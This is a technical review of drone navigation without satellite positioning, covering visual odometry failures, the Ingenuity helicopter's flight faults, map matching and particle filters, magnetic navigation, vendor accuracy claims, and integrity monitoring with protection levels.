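| Vibration | Fast shaking shows up in the IMU data as slow movement | Estimated biases wander, with noise at multiples of the rotor speed |
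| Wrong time stamps | The software compares a picture with motion from another moment | A normal feature count, with mismatches that grow with speed and rotation |
| Hills, where the software assumes flat ground | Nearer ground slides past faster | A computed turn or sideways movement that did not happen |

A monitor that only counts features would detect the shortage of them over sand but miss bad time stamps. It could also miss errors caused by moving water. Suppose a drone hovers over a smooth river that fills the camera's view and carries foam and leaves at 1 metre per second. The features all move together, so RANSAC doesn't reject them. The accelerometers don't reveal the error either, because steady motion involves no acceleration. The drone can follow the current and end up 60 metres downstream after a minute, while its software calculates that it is hovering in place.

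Vibration causes trouble because the software samples the IMU at intervals. If it takes 500 readings a second, shaking at 501 cycles per second looks the same as a slow sway at one cycle per second. Ingenuity's rotors turned up to 47 times a second, so its flight computer read the gyroscopes 3,200 times a second and filtered out vibration at multiples of the rotor speed before reducing the data to 500 readings a second.

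Dust can cause errors in both camera and laser measurements. Grip and colleagues saw no harm from it in outdoor tests, but as a precaution they programmed Ingenuity to use neither sensor within a metre of the ground. Inertial data were accurate enough for the second or so that the last metre took.

Terrain with little visual detail was a known problem on Mars long before Ingenuity. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that visual odometry failed on the 235th Martian day of an earlier rover mission because the camera's view contained too few useful features. A rover can stop and wait for instructions when this happens, but a helicopter in flight cannot.

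Flying more slowly helps, since each feature stays in view for longer. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) found that the position estimate diverged less often in slower flights across 900 runs. They also had the drone create its own features by dropping markers or marking walls, and the combined system cut the position error by about 35 per cent compared with ordinary VIO. Their physical tests had only five runs per configuration, and the drone steered by an external camera system. A bad VIO estimate could spoil the measurements without causing a crash, so the tests provide little evidence of how an aircraft behaves when it has to fly on that estimate.

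### What Ingenuity was built for

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity is the best-documented case of an aircraft flying repeatedly with no satellite navigation and nobody able to intervene. Mars has no navigation satellites, and its magnetic field is too weak for a compass. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) gives the communication delay to Earth as at least five minutes, longer than any flight. Engineers therefore sent the waypoints before each flight and learned the results afterwards.

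NASA planned up to five test flights of the helicopter in 30 days. Grip and colleagues designed the navigation for ground that had plenty of texture and varied in height by no more than about a tenth of the flight height. Each flight was to start and end in an area people had already inspected. Shortly before touchdown, the helicopter stored a picture. Engineers on Earth could match it to known terrain and reset the position by hand, so drift could build up only over a single flight.

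Ingenuity's designers cared more about velocity than position, because a helicopter is unstable without constant correction and the correction depends on the velocity estimate. The landing gear also limited Ingenuity to a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second and a tilt of 15 degrees at touchdown. In 247 simulated flights with varied wind, terrain, ground texture and sensor errors, it landed well within those limits. The simulations presumably did not include sand as featureless as the helicopter later encountered.

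The helicopter had no safe holding mode, so it would land where it was after any serious fault. One such fault was missing 50 updates in a row from the navigation computer, or a tenth of a second of data.

Ingenuity soon did more than it was designed to do. The table shows the original plan, including figures from a JPL seminar, alongside what the helicopter did.

| | Design | Later flights |
|---|---|---|
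| Number of flights | 5 | 72 |
| Height | 5 m | Up to about 24 m |
| Speed over the ground | Up to 2 m/s | 4 m/s by the sixth flight |
| Longest flight by distance | 300 m | 704 m |
| Longest flight by time | 90 s | 170 s within the first 16 flights |
| Ground | Flat and pebbly | Hills, and finally steep, bland sand ripples |

### The timing fault on the sixth flight

On 22 May 2021 Ingenuity climbed to 10 metres and set off on a 150-metre leg at 4 metres per second. About 54 seconds into the flight, one picture was lost between the camera and the navigation software. Every later picture then arrived with the wrong time stamp, a much more serious problem than the lost picture, which alone would have mattered little. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains that the software kept correcting errors that did not exist.

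NASA's account doesn't give the size of the timing error. If it was the interval between two pictures, a thirtieth of a second, an aircraft flying at 4 metres per second would have travelled 13 centimetres in that time. The software would have treated that distance as a navigation error and corrected for it, then done the same with the next picture.

Ingenuity rocked, tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. It still landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. Grip credits the control system's generous stability margin, which allowed for timing errors, and the decision to ignore the camera near the ground. Without the camera's faulty corrections, the helicopter levelled out just before touchdown. If it had still been rocking, it could have hit the ground at more than the 15 degrees its legs were built for.

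Engineers changed the software to tolerate dropped pictures, and the change worked for the next 46 flights. On the 53rd, in July 2023, the camera pipeline lost more pictures than the new software allowed, and Ingenuity landed automatically after 74 seconds of a planned 136. JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) attributes the early landing to pictures that were out of step with the inertial data. It also says that several pictures went missing on the sixth flight, while Grip's account reports one. Either way, a test that only checked how well the software tracked features would not have exposed the fault, which was in how the software matched pictures to times.

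### Hills, then sand

The flat-ground assumption caused navigation errors as the terrain got rougher. If a slope rises to the helicopter's left, the ground on that side is closer to the camera and slides past faster than the ground on the right, much as it would if the helicopter were turning. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* reports that the software interpreted this difference as a veer, and the helicopter veered when it tried to correct course. In November 2022 engineers uploaded elevation maps of the area so that the software could distinguish changes in the ground from the helicopter's movement. The same update let Ingenuity choose a landing spot free of rocks.

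Elevation maps don't help when the ground has no features to track. On 22 December 2023, on its 70th flight, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*. SpaceNews reported that the team's chief engineer later said the navigation was starting to have trouble but stayed within the range of earlier flights. The 71st flight ended in an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit. The helicopter bounced and ploughed through the sand but seemed undamaged.

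Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team work out where the helicopter was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that it climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began its descent 19 seconds after take-off, and at about 20 seconds the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. Pictures that reached Earth six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

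Investigators think poor velocity estimates most likely caused Ingenuity to land on the slope of a sand ripple while moving quickly sideways. Grip told CBS News, in *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*, that the slope was probably the steepest of any flight. The helicopter turned sharply to line up with the slope, which bent its stiff, fast-spinning blades until all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The team first suspected that the blades had hit the ground, but abandoned that explanation because the damage to all four was so similar.

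A rough calculation shows that a small error could do this. About 12 seconds passed between the loss of tracking and reaching the ground. On inertial data alone, a constant acceleration error of about 4 milli-g would build up in that time to a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second, the entire sideways speed allowed at touchdown. On Earth, a tilt error of a quarter of a degree would produce an acceleration error of that size. The position would be wrong by only 3 metres, so a safety case that limited position error but not velocity error would not have covered this accident.

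Ingenuity had no recoverable flight recorder, and Grip said the data were too limited to establish the exact order of events around the landing. Accumulated fatigue or hidden damage from the previous flight may have caused the blades to break just before touchdown. *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, a Space Review article by the head of the team at AeroVironment, which helped build the helicopter, adds that Ingenuity may have started to follow its own shadow during the descent. JPL published its summary before the full NASA technical report, which it expected within weeks. The summary lacks the feature counts and filter data that an assessor would want in order to check the explanation.

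### Leaving the conditions a system was designed for

Before the mission, Grip and colleagues tested the navigation outdoors beyond its normal limits and found that it degraded gracefully, mainly by losing accuracy in horizontal position. Those tests had not produced the failure that occurred on sand, where the system lost the velocity estimate the helicopter needed to land.

Ingenuity's flight record gave little assurance of safety either. By the end of 2023 it had flown 70 times, but mostly over ground with rocks to track, so those flights were weak evidence about sand. All 72 of its flights totaled just over two hours, far too little to show that a drone could meet the requirement in the earlier example, which is to stray undetected no more than once in 100,000 hours.

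The team knew it was flying the helicopter outside its design conditions. The Space Review's article reports that an overwhelming majority wanted to keep pushing it, because it was a technology demonstration and they would learn the most that way. That was a reasonable choice, since nobody was underneath and the planned mission was long complete. A delivery company extending its routes from farmland to a sandy coast would also be taking its drones outside their design conditions, but over people, and would need new evidence for the coast before the first flight there.

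The operational design domain has to describe the ground in terms that someone can check, and "textured terrain" is too vague for that. A usable limit would give the minimum number of features the camera must track at the planned height and speed, and the longest gap the aircraft can cross without them. A survey of the route would have to show that the ground provides those features in the season and light of the flight. Under such a rule, the 71st flight would have counted as a navigation failure, even though the helicopter survived it.

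## Correcting the position against maps

An absolute fix removes the drift of visual-inertial odometry (VIO), because the fix's accuracy depends only on the current match between sensor data and the map. With regular fixes, the drone relies on VIO only between fixes.

### What a fix does to the error

In the earlier example, VIO puts the drone 100 metres along a line and the map match puts it at 88. Software usually combines two such estimates according to how uncertain each one is:

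weight on the map match = (VIO uncertainty)² ÷ ((VIO uncertainty)² + (map uncertainty)²)

If the VIO position estimate is uncertain by 50 metres and the map match by 5, the match gets 99 per cent of the weight and the combined estimate is 88.1 metres. The remaining uncertainty is about 5 metres, however far the drone has flown.

The drone then drifts again until the next fix. The corridor in the earlier example allows 10 metres for position error, so a fix accurate to 3 metres leaves 7 metres for drift. At 2 per cent drift, the drone can fly 350 metres, or about 29 seconds at 12 metres per second, before it needs another fix. At 12 per cent, it can fly only 58 metres, or about 5 seconds.

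The same weighting makes a false match dangerous. If the match is wrong by 200 metres but the software treats it as accurate to 5 metres, the estimate moves 198 metres towards the wrong place in one step, whereas drift builds up gradually.

The table compares the main kinds of map.

| Reference | What the drone needs | Where it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | Downward camera, recent images, fast processor | Varied ground, from about 40 m up | Low flight, fog, snow, uniform crops or forest, changed ground |
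| Building outlines | Downward camera, map of outlines | Towns and suburbs | Open country, new or demolished buildings |
| Heights of terrain, buildings and trees | Lidar or radar, height map | Low flight near tall objects, or higher flight over hills | Flat open ground, felled trees |
| Magnetic anomalies | Sensitive magnetometer, magnetic map, correction for the aircraft's own magnetism | Sea, cloud and darkness | Poorly surveyed areas, interference from the aircraft |

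### Matching pictures from above

Sanket Sharma built an image-matching system for a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera (*NGPS*, 2026). The software predicts the drone's position from its last fix and its speed, then cuts a small square around that spot from a stored satellite image. One neural network picks out distinctive points in the square and in the camera picture, and another pairs them up. If there are at least 20 pairs, the software uses RANSAC to discard the wrong ones and calculates how the camera picture fits over the satellite image. The centre of the fitted picture gives the drone's position.

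The drone gets a fix once or twice a second and uses VIO in between. The software scores each match by how many pairs agree, how closely they line up and how confident the network is. It treats a match with the best possible score as accurate to about 1.25 metres and one with the worst score as accurate to 10 metres, so a poor match has less effect on the estimate.

Sharma tested the system on five flights totalling 47 minutes, at heights of 60 to 150 metres and speeds of no more than 4 metres per second, using a precise satellite receiver as the reference. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, was 2.94 metres, compared with 10.37 metres for VIO alone. The largest error was 6.87 metres. Matching succeeded 87 per cent of the time overall, but only 78 per cent at 150 metres, where the average error rose to 6.04 metres.

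Both stricter and looser matching rules increased the error. When Sharma raised the minimum confidence for each pair from 0.5 to 0.7, the success rate fell to 63 per cent and the error rose to 4.87 metres, because the drone spent longer relying on VIO. Lowering it to 0.3 raised the success rate to 97 per cent, but the extra wrong pairs increased the error to 3.74 metres.

The small search square also limits how large an error the system can correct. The square is 300 pixels wide, or about 90 metres on the ground. If the position estimate is wrong by much more than 45 metres, the drone's true position lies outside the square and the software cannot find it.

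Searching a larger area requires more stored data. At 25 centimetres per pixel, one square kilometre of uncompressed colour imagery takes up about 48 megabytes. A strip 50 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide needs 2.4 gigabytes, while a square 50 kilometres on each side needs 120 gigabytes. Developers can save space by dividing the image into tiles and storing a short numerical description of each. However, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Matching to Tiles* that the spacing of the tiles then limits accuracy. Their tiles are 64 metres wide, so a drone located only by its nearest tile could be 45 metres from that tile's centre. Their network compares the camera picture with four neighbouring tiles and estimates the drone's heading and its position among them. They trained and tested it on Google Earth images, so its accuracy in real flight is still unknown.

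A town's layout changes less with the seasons than its appearance does. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes software that finds the buildings in a series of pictures and draws triangles between neighbouring ones. The software describes each triangle by its angles, its perimeter and the shapes of its three buildings, then searches a public database of building outlines for similar groups of triangles. Each match counts as a vote for a position, and the correct matches stand out because their votes agree while the others are scattered across the map.

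This method can locate a drone whose position is known only roughly. Terlizzi and Fathian tested it on seven flights at a height of about 100 metres. When the software searched an area of 254 square kilometres, it found the position to within 100 metres on all seven flights, with final errors of about 4 to 38 metres. When the search area grew to 452 square kilometres, it failed on two flights, including the one that had produced the smallest error, 4.3 metres, in the smaller area. A developer therefore can't assume that a system that is accurate in one search area will still locate the drone in a larger one.

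### Matching heights near the ground

Close to the ground, a camera captures walls and the undersides of trees, which look nothing like a satellite image. Werner and colleagues' drone had to stay below 25 metres, so they matched heights instead of images. Their software uses the lidar map of the drone's surroundings to record the highest point in each one-metre square. It then keeps only the places where the height changes by more than 5 metres, which excludes fences, cars and bushes and leaves mostly the edges of buildings and trees.

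The software makes the same kind of outline from survey data published by the state of Bavaria. It then slides the drone's small outline across this larger one and scores the fit at every position. Because it compares changes in height, it doesn't need the drone's height above sea level, which a barometer measures poorly. It needs a compass to align the drone's outline with north.

Several places on the map often match the drone's measurements almost equally well, especially among similar houses. Choosing the best match each time would make the estimated position jump around the map, so the software tracks several possible positions until later measurements distinguish between them.

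### A particle filter, step by step

A particle filter tracks many guesses, or "particles", at once. In this invented example, a drone flies along a straight track. The map has houses at 300 and 600 metres, a wood at 700 metres and fields elsewhere.

1. Spread: the software places five guesses at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 metres and gives each a weight of 20 per cent.
2. Move: VIO measures 100 metres of forward movement, so the software moves every guess forward by 100 metres. A real filter also adds a small random shift to each guess to allow for VIO's errors.
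3. Weight: the camera detects houses. The software multiplies a guess's weight by 0.8 if the map has houses there and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the weights to add up to 100 per cent.
4. Resample: the software draws five new guesses from the old ones at random, with heavily weighted guesses more likely to be drawn, and gives the new ones equal weights.

After the third step, the guesses look like this:

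| Position of the guess | On the map | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | Field | 0.1 | 5% |
| 300 m | Houses | 0.8 | 42% |
| 400 m | Field | 0.1 | 5% |
| 500 m | Field | 0.1 | 5% |
| 600 m | Houses | 0.8 | 42% |

Suppose the draw produces two guesses at 300 metres, two at 600 and one at 400. The picture of houses fitted 300 and 600 metres equally well. The drone then flies another 100 metres and detects a wood. Only the two guesses that have moved from 600 to 700 metres fit the map, and together they now hold 84 per cent of the weight.

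The software also has to turn the guesses into a single position for steering. After the first picture, their weighted average is 437 metres, in a field between the two groups of houses. Werner and colleagues often saw their guesses split into separate clusters like this, so their software uses the centre of the largest cluster. That avoids a position in the gap between clusters, but the largest cluster can still be the wrong one.

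### The SPRIN-D contest

SPRIN-D, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, ran the competition that Werner and colleagues won at Erding airbase in Bavaria. Nine European teams took part. The rules banned reconnaissance flights and home-made maps of the site, but each team had two practice slots of two hours. On the last day the organisers handed out the printed map of the 9-kilometre course 30 minutes before the start, and each team had two hours to reach as many waypoints as it could.

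Only three teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Two of them drifted so badly that neither reached more than two waypoints. According to Werner and colleagues, the biggest difficulty was getting reliable odometry on board, which a drone needs before it can use a map. Some teams tried satellite images but found them highly unreliable at that height.

The winners list six flights at the contest site. The errors are root-mean-square figures, and the odometry already includes a compass correction.

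| Length | Terrain | Odometry error | Error with map matching | Why the flight ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 939 m | Town | 31 m | 10 m | Test finished |
| 1,023 m | Town | 27 m | 6 m | Software fault |
| 872 m | Town and field | 14 m | 11 m | Low battery |
| 1,256 m | Forest | 53 m | 7 m | Hardware fault |
| 1,371 m | Forest | 8 m | 9 m | Low battery |
| 939 m | Town and field | 9 m | 11 m | Low battery |

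Map matching kept the error to about 11 metres or less, while the error from odometry alone reached 53 metres. The correction helped most where odometry was poor. On the last two flights it made the position slightly worse, but the difference is too small to mean much. Nobody had a satellite reference during the contest, so the team reconstructed the true path by hand from landmarks, which it could place to within an estimated 5 metres. Two of the flights are listed with exactly the same length and duration, which may be a copying error.

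None of the listed flights came close to 9 kilometres. Three were longer than a kilometre, and the list attributes one ending to the battery, one to a software fault and one to a hardware failsafe. Werner and colleagues nevertheless write that batteries consistently ended these flights. They also mention a faulty Wi-Fi card that restarted the onboard computer in flight. For an unsupervised flight, such a restart is at least as serious as a position error of 11 metres.

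The navigation system contributed to the battery problem because its lidar map covered only a small area around the drone, which limited the drone's speed. The longest flight averaged 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, the full course would take about an hour and three-quarters, but the battery ran low after 16 minutes.

The compass was sometimes wrong by up to 30 degrees, enough to put a drone 50 metres to the side of its intended path after 100 metres of flight. Map matching could correct this near buildings and trees. In open fields there was little to match, so the drone mostly relied on odometry.

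The best evidence that the drone could recover from a large position error comes from a test before the contest, when the team had a satellite reference. They deliberately started the software with a position 32 metres from the true one. The drone flew with the wrong position until its lidar detected trees. The software then began to correct the error, which was down to about 4 metres by the end of the 495-metre flight.

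### When the map is out of date

The particle filter can also go wrong when the ground has changed since the survey. Suppose the drone in the earlier example is really at 400 metres, over houses built after the survey. The map still shows a field there, so the correct guess gets only 5 per cent of the weight. When the software draws five new guesses, there is a 76 per cent chance that none of them is the correct one. The filter can't return to that position unless random shifts or newly added guesses bring it back. Real filters use many more guesses, so they lose the correct one less easily, but repeated bad matches have the same effect.

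*Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures how much old maps matter. In its simulations, a drone starts at an unknown position and has to reach a known goal using only its camera and a map. The software divides the map into overlapping tiles and uses a neural network that others had already trained to weight each guess of the drone's position by how closely its tile resembles the camera picture. It then takes the average of the guesses as the drone's position and steers straight for the goal. A run succeeds if the drone reaches the goal without leaving the map or flying more than twice the straight-line distance.

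They compared this with a conventional pipeline that keeps a single position estimate, and with controllers trained by trial and error.

| Method | Success with mildly changed maps | Success after disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Best trained controller | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Single-estimate pipeline | 0.51 | 0.08 |

The mildly changed maps came from Swiss aerial photographs of the same places, typically taken about three years apart. The disaster maps paired satellite images from before and after disasters that destroyed buildings. When a building was missing, the single-estimate pipeline could match the wrong place with high confidence, and it had no second estimate to check the match against. The particle filter did much better, but it still failed in about one run in eleven on the mildly changed maps and two in five on the disaster maps. These rates are far too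 high for a drone that flies over people with no other way to catch the error.

Gao and colleagues also derived how quickly a filter can reject a wrong position. They define a margin, which is the average evidence that one picture provides against a particular wrong guess:

margin = terrain distinctiveness − map staleness

Distinctiveness is how badly the map at the wrong position matches what the camera sees, and staleness is how badly the map at the true position matches it. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another.

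The evidence from successive pictures adds up on a logarithmic scale. If the margin is 0.5 per picture, ten pictures reduce the wrong guess's weight, relative to the right one's, to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, of its starting value. If changes on the ground cut the margin to 0.1, the same reduction takes 50 pictures. If staleness exceeds distinctiveness, the margin is negative and the wrong guess tends to gain weight as the flight goes on. These figures ignore random variation between pictures. Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for it, in which the number of pictures needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin can require four times as many.

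A drone can't change the margin at a given place, but it can choose which places to fly over. Gao and colleagues tested detours towards more distinctive ground when the drone's position was unclear. The detours did not clearly improve the success rate on either set of maps, and they made flights on the Swiss maps less efficient. A detour could still help where distinctiveness varies sharply, such as between open water and a coastline, but they did not test that case separately.

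The result assumes a fixed height, a camera that points straight down and no obstacles. The test pictures were also cut from aerial and satellite images, so they had no motion blur or tilt. On a real drone at 100 metres, an uncorrected camera tilt of 10 degrees moves the centre of the picture by about 18 metres on the ground. The guarantee also does not cover the early part of the flight, when the average of the guesses may lie between two clusters and send the drone the wrong way. In open air this only lengthens the flight, as Gao and colleagues note, but in a corridor 100 metres wide it could take the drone outside the permitted area.

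The two parts of the margin need different evidence in a safety case. A developer can calculate distinctiveness before the flight by checking how many distant places on the map look alike. To assess staleness, the developer needs newer pictures of the route that show what has changed since the survey. A limit on the map's age helps, but a flood can make a map useless within a day.

### Magnetic anomalies

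On routes with no buildings, trees or visible ground to match, a drone can use magnetic navigation, which relies on small variations in the strength of the Earth's magnetic field caused by differences in the rocks of the crust. These anomalies are often tens or hundreds of nanoteslas, in a total field of roughly 50,000 nanoteslas. A single reading fits many places, so the software compares a series of readings along the flight with a magnetic map.

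A compass, by contrast, uses only the direction of the field. The Czech drone's compass failed near steel-reinforced concrete. Steel also interferes with magnetic navigation, including the steel in the aircraft itself. Electric currents in the wiring and motors add their own fields, which change with the throttle. SandboxAQ's AQNav uses AI to filter out this interference, according to GPS World's *SandboxAQ and Acubed advance magnetic navigation*. Height also limits magnetic navigation, because the anomalies become weaker and smoother further from the ground.

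The method worked in real time on a large aircraft before 2026. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MagNav project successfully demonstrates real-time magnetic navigation* reports flights on a C-17A military transport in California. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a longer test with Honeywell. An Embraer 170 jet flew between Seattle's Puget Sound and southern Alaska, including 4 hours and 23 minutes without GPS. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* describes the flight as a round trip.

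The DIU, which ran the programme, said that the position was 89 per cent more accurate than with older backup methods such as radar mapping and visual cues, Airforce Technology reports. This figure is relative, so the magnetic system was wrong by 1.1 kilometres if the backup was wrong by 10 kilometres, or by 110 metres if the backup was wrong by 1 kilometre. MiGFlug's *GPS Off for Four Hours* also urges caution about the comparison. The backup may have been easy to beat, because radar mapping and visual cues work poorly over open sea, as the DIU itself acknowledges.

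A small drone has less room to keep the magnetometer away from motors and wiring. D'Urso (2026), in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*, reports that AQNav flew in summer 2026 on Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack, a military drone cheap enough to lose. The test paired magnetic navigation with a visual system. The two makers announced the result themselves and called it a success. This is useful evidence that the equipment can fly on such a drone, but it does not establish how accurate the equipment is.

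Combining references makes sense because they fail in different conditions. Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes flight tests of software that combines vision, terrain, gravity and magnetic data with a star tracker and radio signals. A developer still has to check that the references are independent. For example, fog disables both image matching and VIO when they share a camera, but it doesn't disable a magnetometer.

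### Long flights and median errors

The San Francisco company Theseus has also tested visual map matching over a much longer distance. By its own figures, reported in Defence Blog's *Theseus tests GPS-denied navigation system over 550 km flight*, its system flew about 564 kilometres over central Florida in 5 hours and 22 minutes. The median error quoted for the flight, about 52 metres, is harder to trace to an original report and deserves less weight. If it is right, the system was far more accurate than VIO, which would be off by about 11 kilometres after that distance at 2 per cent drift.

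A median error of 52 metres means that the error was larger than 52 metres half the time, with no limit given on how much larger. The median is also far above the 10 metres that the example corridor allows. A result from Florida, where the ground is flat and snow is rare, would not support a claim about mountains in winter.

*Multiple Test Analysis* (2025), from Inertial Labs, the maker of a similar system, covers 18 flights on a Cessna 172 light aircraft, with satellite navigation switched off for 40 to 153 kilometres. The mean error was 16.55 metres, and half of the horizontal errors were within 13.22 metres. Evening flights with an infrared camera were about as accurate as the others. The crew always switched satellite navigation off after the aircraft was established on its route, so the flights don't cover a drone that takes off under jamming.

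Inertial Labs' *VINS GNSS-Denied Navigation Performance Across Multiple Flight Tests* advertises these results as "sub-20 m accuracy over 150 km". Only one of the 18 flights covered more than 150 kilometres without satellite navigation, and its error was 25.28 metres. The errors on three other flights also exceeded 20 metres, and the largest was 35.09 metres.

Those figures are averages over whole flights. On one daytime test flight, the north–south error briefly reached about 150 metres before returning to within 50. Inertial Labs attributes the largest errors to the ground below rather than the length of the flight. Unlike a drifting estimate, a map-matched position can be accurate for 100 kilometres and then become inaccurate over one valley.

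An assessor cannot estimate how often large errors occur from the median alone, because the errors do not all follow a bell curve. If they did, a median of 13.22 metres would mean that only one horizontal error in 100,000 exceeded 54 metres, and an error of 150 metres would be so unlikely that it should never happen, yet one occurred within 18 flights. Large errors come from bad matches or from stretches without any matches, so a bell curve that describes the small errors from good matches does not predict them.

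A safety case therefore needs a protection level, which is a bound that the true position error should exceed only with a stated small probability. The aircraft has to calculate this bound during the flight. Over the valley where the map match fails, the bound has to grow at least as fast as the error.

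## Detecting that the position is wrong

Suppose one navigation system is always wrong by 8 metres. A second is wrong by 1 metre on 999 fixes out of 1,000 and by 200 metres on the other. The second has a lower average error, about 1.2 metres, but at one fix per second it makes three or four 200-metre errors an hour. The corridor in the earlier example allows 10 metres for position error, so only the first system can keep a drone inside it.

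Published figures mostly describe typical errors. *AeroMap3D* (2026), for example, reports an average map-matching error of 5.88 metres and a 95th-percentile error of 11.25 metres, and leaves the handling of uncertainty to future work. The European Space Agency (ESA) treats accuracy as a property of the whole system, and integrity as a real-time criterion for deciding whether to use the system.

### Alert limits and protection levels

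Aviation describes integrity with four quantities.

| Term | Meaning | In the example corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error the flight can tolerate | 10 m |
| Integrity risk | The probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Protection level | A bound, computed in flight, that the true error should exceed only with the permitted integrity risk | Must stay below 10 m |
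| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay between the error passing the alert limit and the warning | 2 seconds for a sudden error |

The 2 seconds come from the corridor's dimensions. A drone on the centre line is 50 metres from the edge. It needs 24 metres to stop and 2 for path-following error, so it must start braking before it is 24 metres off the line. If a bad map fix shifts the position estimate by 200 metres and the drone flies sideways at 12 metres per second to correct the apparent error, it covers those 24 metres in 2 seconds.

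The software cannot measure the true error in flight, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is 8 metres, the flight continues. If it is 15 metres, the software declares the position unavailable, even though the true error may be only 3 metres. The dangerous case is a true error of 25 metres with a protection level of 8 metres, known in aviation as hazardously misleading information. A developer could prevent this by always setting the protection level very high, but it would then always exceed the alert limit and the drone could never fly.

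### How a satellite receiver checks itself

A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite. It has four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. Any further satellite provides a check. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses this redundancy in four steps:

1. Calculate the position that best fits all the measured distances.
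2. Work out what each distance should be from that position.
3. Subtract the expected distances from the measured ones, divide each difference by its normal error, then square the results and add them up.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, treat at least one signal as faulty.

The receiver can detect a single fault with five satellites, and with six it can usually find the faulty signal by leaving out each satellite in turn until the rest agree.

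Some faults leave little trace in these differences, because part of the fault looks exactly like a change of position and the calculation absorbs it. The protection level has to cover what the test could miss. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt the standard formula to cameras:

protection level = (worst slope × largest fault the test could miss) + (multiplier × normal uncertainty)

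The slope is the position error, in metres, per unit of disagreement that the test can measure. The risk limits in the runway example imply that the largest fault the test can miss is about 7 units and that the multiplier is about 4.6. With an invented slope of 2 metres per unit and a normal uncertainty of 3 metres, the protection level is (2 × 7) + (4.6 × 3), or about 28 metres. A position that is usually accurate to 3 metres would then be unusable in a corridor with a 10-metre alert limit.

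### A consistency test with numbers

A GPS-denied drone can run a similar test on its other sources. It predicts its position from visual-inertial odometry (VIO), compares the prediction with a map fix, and scores the disagreement:

score = disagreement² ÷ (prediction uncertainty² + fix uncertainty²)

Suppose each source has an uncertainty of 10 metres along each horizontal axis, so the denominator is 10² + 10² = 200. A fix that disagrees with the predicted position by 25 metres scores 625 ÷ 200 = 3.1, and one that disagrees by 45 metres scores 10.1. If the errors follow bell curves and the stated uncertainties are right, only 1 per cent of good fixes score above 9.2. With 9.2 as the threshold, the software accepts the first fix and rejects the second.

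The test accepts disagreements of up to 43 metres, so a pass is poor evidence that the error is below 10 metres. It also rejects too many good fixes. At one fix per second, a 1 per cent false alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 27.6 would cut the rate to one in a million fixes, but the test would then accept disagreements of up to 74 metres.

A failed test does not show which source is wrong. If the software always rejects the map fix and continues with VIO, its position uncertainty grows and the test accepts larger disagreements. Once the prediction is uncertain by 50 metres, a fix 150 metres away passes at the original threshold. A third independent source can show which of the two is wrong.

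### Why a slow error passes

Now suppose the map fixes go wrong gradually, each one 5 metres further off than the last. The two sources have equal uncertainty, so the software moves its estimate halfway towards each fix. The next prediction starts from that estimate, so, ignoring random noise, the disagreement between prediction and fix levels off at 10 metres, which scores only 0.5. Every fix passes easily, although the estimated position is wrong by 55 metres after 12 fixes.

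*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) analyses the same weakness for false satellite signals and sets out the conditions under which they still pass the statistical checks of a filter's monitor.

Software can look for a lasting bias by averaging the disagreements, since averaging cancels random errors but not a steady bias. In this example, the average crosses the 1 per cent threshold after 21 fixes, when the position is already wrong by 100 metres. A better defence is to keep a second position track that never uses the suspect source. The disagreement between the two tracks keeps growing, although the second track's own drift eventually limits what the comparison can detect.

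### Why the satellite method does not carry over to cameras

RAIM relies on satellite failure rates established over years of monitoring. Neural networks that locate landmarks have no such record. Bruvik and colleagues assume that their network misplaces each runway corner once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. If the true rate were one in 100, two of the four corners would be wrong together in about 6 images in 10,000. That is 60 times the total risk they allow, and with only four corners the method cannot check for double faults. The formula would still produce a bound, but it would be invalid.

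Camera faults also tend to occur together. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) applied the RAIM test to a network that finds runway corners. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted both ends, so the test caught the error. When the researchers put the same error into all their validation images, the test scores were clearly separate from normal ones. However, if all the corners shift in the same way, a wrong aircraft position can fit them perfectly, and the test does not detect the error.

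The network's stated uncertainties were also about 20 per cent too small. If the uncertainties in the two-source test above were understated by that much, the false alarm rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

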